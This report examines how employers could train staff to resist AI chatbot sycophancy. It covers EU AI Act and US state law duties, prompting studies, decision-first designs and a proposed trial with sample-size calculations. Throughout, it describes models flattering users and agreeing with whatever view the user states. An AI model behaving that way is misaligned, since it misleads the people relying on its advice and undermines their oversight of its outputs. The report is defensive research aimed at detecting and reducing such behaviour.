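Employers in the European Union have a legal duty to support AI training for their staff, but the duty doesn't mention flattery or require the training to be effective. An employer who wants to protect operators from flattery therefore has to choose the content and test whether it helps. Some evidence supports a few habits. The one with the most direct evidence changes what the chatbot writes, so it doesn't rely on the operator spotting flattery.

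### What the law requires

Article 4 of the EU's 2024 AI Act originally required companies that develop AI systems (providers) and organisations that use them (deployers) to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that text on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers gave the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

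*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. A company could probably comply by running a sensible course without checking whether staff made better decisions afterwards. The Act's definition of AI literacy, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, includes awareness of AI's risks and possible harms. That is broad enough to cover sycophancy, though it doesn't name it.

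Article 14 sets a more specific duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as some of those used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Providers must supply these systems in a way that helps the people overseeing them stay alert to their own automation bias. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses like these and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*). The 2026 amendments postponed these dates by 16 and 12 months respectively. Under Article 26, deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence (Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*).

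Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt it will do much to reduce automation bias. Providers must make overseers aware of the bias, while deployers control several of its causes, such as workload. Providers may simply display a notice. Or they may encourage overseers to doubt outputs too much, because wrongly rejected outputs would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions rather than the provider.

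Awareness of automation bias also addresses only part of the problem. An overseer who has learned that people rely too much on machines may still not know that the machine's answer can depend on what the overseer told it.

American states have concentrated on children and on companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced this year, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that twelve states passed companion chatbot laws in the first half of the year. Most of the bills require a chatbot to disclose that it is AI. New York and Washington also require a reminder every three hours in long conversations, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). This kind of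 label had no detectable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

New York has gone further by restricting the chatbot instead of warning the user. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the governor signed a law on 28 October 2026 against a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots that talk to under-18s. According to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026), one of these features is "flattery or sycophancy". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and doesn't protect adults at work. A California Assembly analysis of another bill, which defines "sycophantic", lists an exemption for companion chatbots that employers provide only to their staff.

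### What existing courses teach

Few standard courses seem to cover sycophancy. *Sycophancy Warnings*, one person's online review, looked at material from training companies, consultancies and public bodies, including the US Department of Defense and Britain's National Health Service, and found no mention of sycophancy. The review gives 97% confidence in its conclusion, which is too high because the search could easily have missed courses. It also left out internal training at AI developers such as Google and Anthropic.

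*It agrees because you pushed back* is an online module about spotting sycophancy. It warns that someone who tells the model "I really think it's wrong" is testing their own confidence rather than the model's. The UK government's AI Security Institute advises users on phrasing. Neither is standard workplace training. AI Campus, a German learning platform, recommends two free courses in *EU AI Act* (2026), its announcement about the new Article 4. One is an introduction to AI and the other is a guide to the Act, but the announcement doesn't mention sycophancy.

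### Four habits and what they change

A programme could teach or build in four habits. They act at different points, and all of them take time.

| Habit | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write down a judgement and the reasons before consulting the AI | The user | Time on every decision; may harden a first opinion |
| Ask a neutral question instead of stating a view | The model's output | Remembering to do it; the model may lack useful context |
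| Ask for the strongest opposing case | The model's output, and then the user's reasoning | More to read and check; objections to sound plans too |
| Use software that hides the advice until the user has decided | The setting | Slower and less popular; someone has to build it |

An operator who spends an extra minute on each of 1,000 outputs a month loses nearly 17 hours. Most employers would have to reserve these habits for decisions where a mistake is expensive or hard to reverse.

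### Asking without giving a view

The main study of neutral questions comes from the AI Security Institute. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that varied in three ways:

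- The claim appeared as a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that…") or a conviction ("I am convinced that…").
- The belief or conviction belonged either to "I" or to "the user".
- The statement either affirmed the claim or denied it.

This gave 440 prompts. The researchers put each one to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten times, and two AI models graded the replies from 0 to 15 for features such as flattery and excessive agreement. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored about 3.6 points higher (24% of the scale). Among the statements, plain claims drew the least sycophancy and convictions the most. Statements phrased with "I" drew somewhat more than those phrased with "the user".

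Part of that gap may come from the measure itself, because a reply can hardly agree too much with someone who hasn't given an opinion. A second experiment is more useful for designing a programme. It kept the users' statements, but a model rewrote them as questions before they were answered. In one version, the same model rewrote the statement and answered the question. In another, a separate model did the rewriting and passed on only the question. In a third version, included for comparison, the model was told to answer "without being sycophantic".

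On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the plain instruction lowered sycophancy by 0.62, rewriting by the same AI model by 0.97, and rewriting by a separate AI model by 1.68. Hiding the user's opinion from the model that answers therefore worked much better than telling the model to ignore it.

Dubois and colleagues caution that they used artificial prompts and single replies. Their questions also had no right answers, so the study can't show that neutral questions lead to more accurate advice. No people took part in it, and the closest test with users is the prompting lesson by Koyuturk and colleagues, which reduced copying of users' errors but didn't significantly improve their final rankings.

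Asking a neutral question is also harder than it sounds. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 everyday choices, such as what to call a cat or which job to take. Each choice had two reasonable options. Parikh asked about both, and the models could answer only yes or no. The table shows how often they said yes on average.

| Wording | Neutral question | Claim ending in "right?" | Claim ending in "maybe?" |
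|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

A model that consistently preferred one option would say yes to half of these questions. The models said yes to 71%, so they must often have approved both options when asked about them separately. Someone who asks only about their favourite will therefore usually get a yes, even with a neutral-looking question such as "Should I go with Luna?" Naming both options largely removes this problem, although the models then often said no to both. An operator would probably do better to ask which of two options is stronger and why, but Parikh didn't test that form.

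The last column also complicates the advice from Dubois and colleagues. They found that models were more sycophantic when users sounded more certain, while almost every model in Parikh's study agreed more with a tentative user than with one who asked for confirmation. Models may behave differently when giving yes-or-no answers than when writing full replies. But when Parikh had the user state a preference first ("I've settled on Luna"), agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Both studies indicate that revealing a preference is a mistake, and Parikh's results suggest that sounding unsure about it doesn't help.

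A course should therefore teach people to leave out their preference and name the alternatives. It shouldn't rely on a particular phrase, because one that works on this year's model may not work on the next. In several model families, when a claim ended in "right?", older versions agreed more and newer ones agreed less.

### Asking for the other side

Even a neutral question may get a one-sided answer, and asking for the opposing case can supply what the answer left out. The idea comes from *Considering the Opposite*, a 1984 paper by the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Without special instructions, people found the study on their own side more convincing, and their views grew stronger.

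In one experiment, telling people to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference. The bias largely disappeared in another group, who were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study they were evaluating the same way if it had produced the opposite result. People evidently needed a specific instruction, which fits the poor record of general warnings about flattery.

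The participants came up with the opposing case themselves. A chatbot can now write it for users, which saves effort and may raise points they would never have thought of. But this also removes some of the thinking that may have made the original method work, and nobody seems to have shown that reading a chatbot's objections protects people as well as coming up with their own.

A chatbot asked for objections will raise some even when a plan is good, so a persuasive case against an invoice is almost no evidence that the invoice is wrong. Operators need to learn to look for objections they can check, such as a purchase order with no unpaid line, and to ignore how forceful the case sounds. Otherwise, asking for objections will only make them reject more sound work.

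### Deciding before seeing the advice

Software can make people think first, so they don't have to remember to do it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), borrowing the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine. Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

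People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need it least.

A later test with professionals was less encouraging. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, in *Who Goes First?* (2022), asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They took no longer overall. The result is tentative because the sample was so small, but it looks more like general suspicion of the AI than better judgement.

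In both experiments, the AI gave its advice without being given the person's view. But if an operator records a wrong answer and a flattering chatbot then agrees with it, the operator has no conflict to notice, and having written the answer down may make them more attached to it. Passing the recorded answer to the chatbot could even cause the flattery, so the software should keep the operator's first judgement hidden from it.

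With that precaution, a written judgement is still worth having. The operator can check whether the AI added a reason or only repeated theirs. The employer also gets a record of how often people were right before and after consulting the system, which it needs to find out whether the system helps.

### Fixing the model instead

The most direct evidence is for changing the chatbot's input, so an employer might reasonably ask why it should train operators at all. It can add a rewriting step to its system once, and the step will work for every operator, including those who learned little from the course. The AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary recommends that developers add such an instruction. However, rewriting can drop details that the operator included for a good reason.

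Developers could do more than employers to reduce sycophancy. Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), call for independent audits, published tests for sycophancy, executives with personal responsibility for it, and recalls of products whose makers can't control it. None of these measures relies on users. Nguyen, Meyer and Levine doubt that companies will adopt them voluntarily, since flattery may help to keep customers. Relying on training could make developers even less likely to act if it let them treat sycophancy as the user's responsibility.

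The case for training is that operators have to work with the models that exist. Dubois and colleagues found GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o, but Conlon and Schwardmann found no such trend in one-sided arguments, and Parikh's 106 models included several released in autumn 2026. Even a model that never flattered would sometimes be wrong, and an operator who knows how to check an invoice would still catch some of its mistakes.

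An employer should probably change the AI system first, because that is cheaper than a course, and then test whether training adds anything. To measure how much sycophancy remains, the employer can use the method in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), which presents a model with an opinion and, separately, with the opposite opinion. A model that agrees with both is following the user. The tested model agreed 93% of the time on the topics where it behaved this way.

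### A trial that could answer the question

No published trial has followed trained operators for a year and measured whether they resist flattery in their own work. A large employer could run one, randomly assigning operators to the programme or to an equally long course on another subject. The programme would teach the habits above using two methods that have worked elsewhere, practice with feedback and first-hand experience of the system's failures. Where operators sit together and share tips, assigning whole teams would be safer.

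The tests would be ordinary-looking cases with known answers, mixed into everyday work three and twelve months after the course. Operators would agree at the start to occasional tests, but wouldn't know when to expect them. A supervisor would stop any wrong decision before it reached a customer. Operators would get no feedback until the end, because feedback on the first test would train the untrained group.

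The cases need to cover four situations, since a test with only flattering replies would reward people for rejecting everything.

| Operator's first view | AI's reply | Correct response | What a mistake suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Agrees | Reject it | The flattery worked |
| Right | Agrees | Accept it | General suspicion |
| Right | Disagrees | Keep the first view | Automation bias |
| Wrong | Disagrees | Change the first view | Stubbornness or distrust of the AI |

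Prepared replies make the test the same for everyone. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), for example, showed each participant four correct and four incorrect AI answers generated in advance. But to prepare a flattering reply, the testers must know what the operator will think, so they would need cases that lead most people to the same wrong guess. Prepared replies also don't change with the question, so an operator who has learned to ask neutrally would get the same flattering answer as everyone else, and the test would miss the improvement. Some cases therefore need a live model, with a record of what each person asked.

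By the twelfth month, the test should include a type of task the course didn't cover. Operators who practised on invoices might have to assess a summary of a contract dispute. If they improve only on invoices, the employer needs a separate lesson for each type of decision.

The main outcome should be the share of final decisions that are correct. The trial should also report d′ and c, to separate skill at spotting flattery from general suspicion, and the time each decision took. Confidence is worth recording too, because flattery can make people surer of a decision without changing it. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how certain they were that a choice close to theirs was the best one. Many of their tasks had no right answer, so they couldn't reward people for accurate confidence, but an employer who knows the right answers could. Ratings of trust in the AI can't replace any of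 these measures.

The analysis should count everyone assigned to the course as trained, including those who didn't finish it. Otherwise, as in the San Diego phishing trial, more careful people may be more likely to end up in the trained group. The employer could also switch on the rewriting step for a random half of each group, which would show whether training still helps once the system has improved.

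### How many operators it would take

The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. The numerator is 15.68.

For d = 0.15, the smallest effect of interest to Ibrahim and colleagues, n is 15.68 / 0.0225, or about 700 per group. For d = 0.26, the average in the classroom trials of debiasing, n is 15.68 / 0.0676, or about 230. If a fifth of the staff left within the year, the employer would need to start with about 870 or 290 per group. Assigning whole teams also raises the numbers, because colleagues tend to resemble each other. With teams of ten and a modest correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the trial needs 45% more people, or about 1,000 per group for the smaller effect, before allowing for staff who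 leave.

Few employers have that many operators doing similar work, but they can partly make up for it by testing each person on more cases. Suppose operators get flattering cases right 50% of the time on average, their true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the course adds 4 points. With only four such cases each, their scores have a standard deviation of about 26 points, mostly because of luck, so the effect size is 4 / 26, or 0.15. With 20 cases each, the standard deviation falls to about 15 points and the same 4-point gain gives an effect size of 0.27, so the trial needs about 215 people per group instead of nearly 700.

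Twenty cases spread over several weeks would also be less conspicuous than twenty in a day. An employer with 50 operators would still have to run the test with other employers or accept that it could detect only a large effect, about 0.8 with two groups of 25.

### Why most flags would be wrong

A trial like this would probably use about equal numbers of flattering and sound cases, because that is the most efficient way to measure both kinds of error. Real work has a different mix, which can make the results look much worse.

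Take the hypothetical trainee from earlier, who after the course flags 70% of flattering outputs and 38% of sound ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, the share of flags that are right is

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.38) = 65%

Now suppose that only 10% of the outputs at work are flattering. The share becomes

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 0.070 / 0.412 = 17%

Five out of six flags would be false alarms. Before the course, the trainee flagged 50% of flattering outputs and 20% of sound ones, and 22% of the flags were right, so the course would have made each flag less likely to be right. For half the flags to be right while the trainee still catches 70% of the flattery, the trainee could flag no more than about 8% of sound outputs. That requires a d′ of roughly 1.9, more than twice the trainee's.

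Trainees may well give up flagging if they keep finding nothing wrong. An employer can reduce that risk by making flagged outputs quick to check. The trainee could ask the question again in a new conversation, leaving out their own view and naming both options, and investigate further only if the answer changed. Suppose the answer changed for 80% of the flattering outputs and 10% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 outputs, the trainee would flag 412 and ask again about each. About 90 would need a full check, and 56 of those, or 62%, would be flattery. The 80% and 10% are only illustrative, but an employer could measure the real rates on its own system before training anyone.
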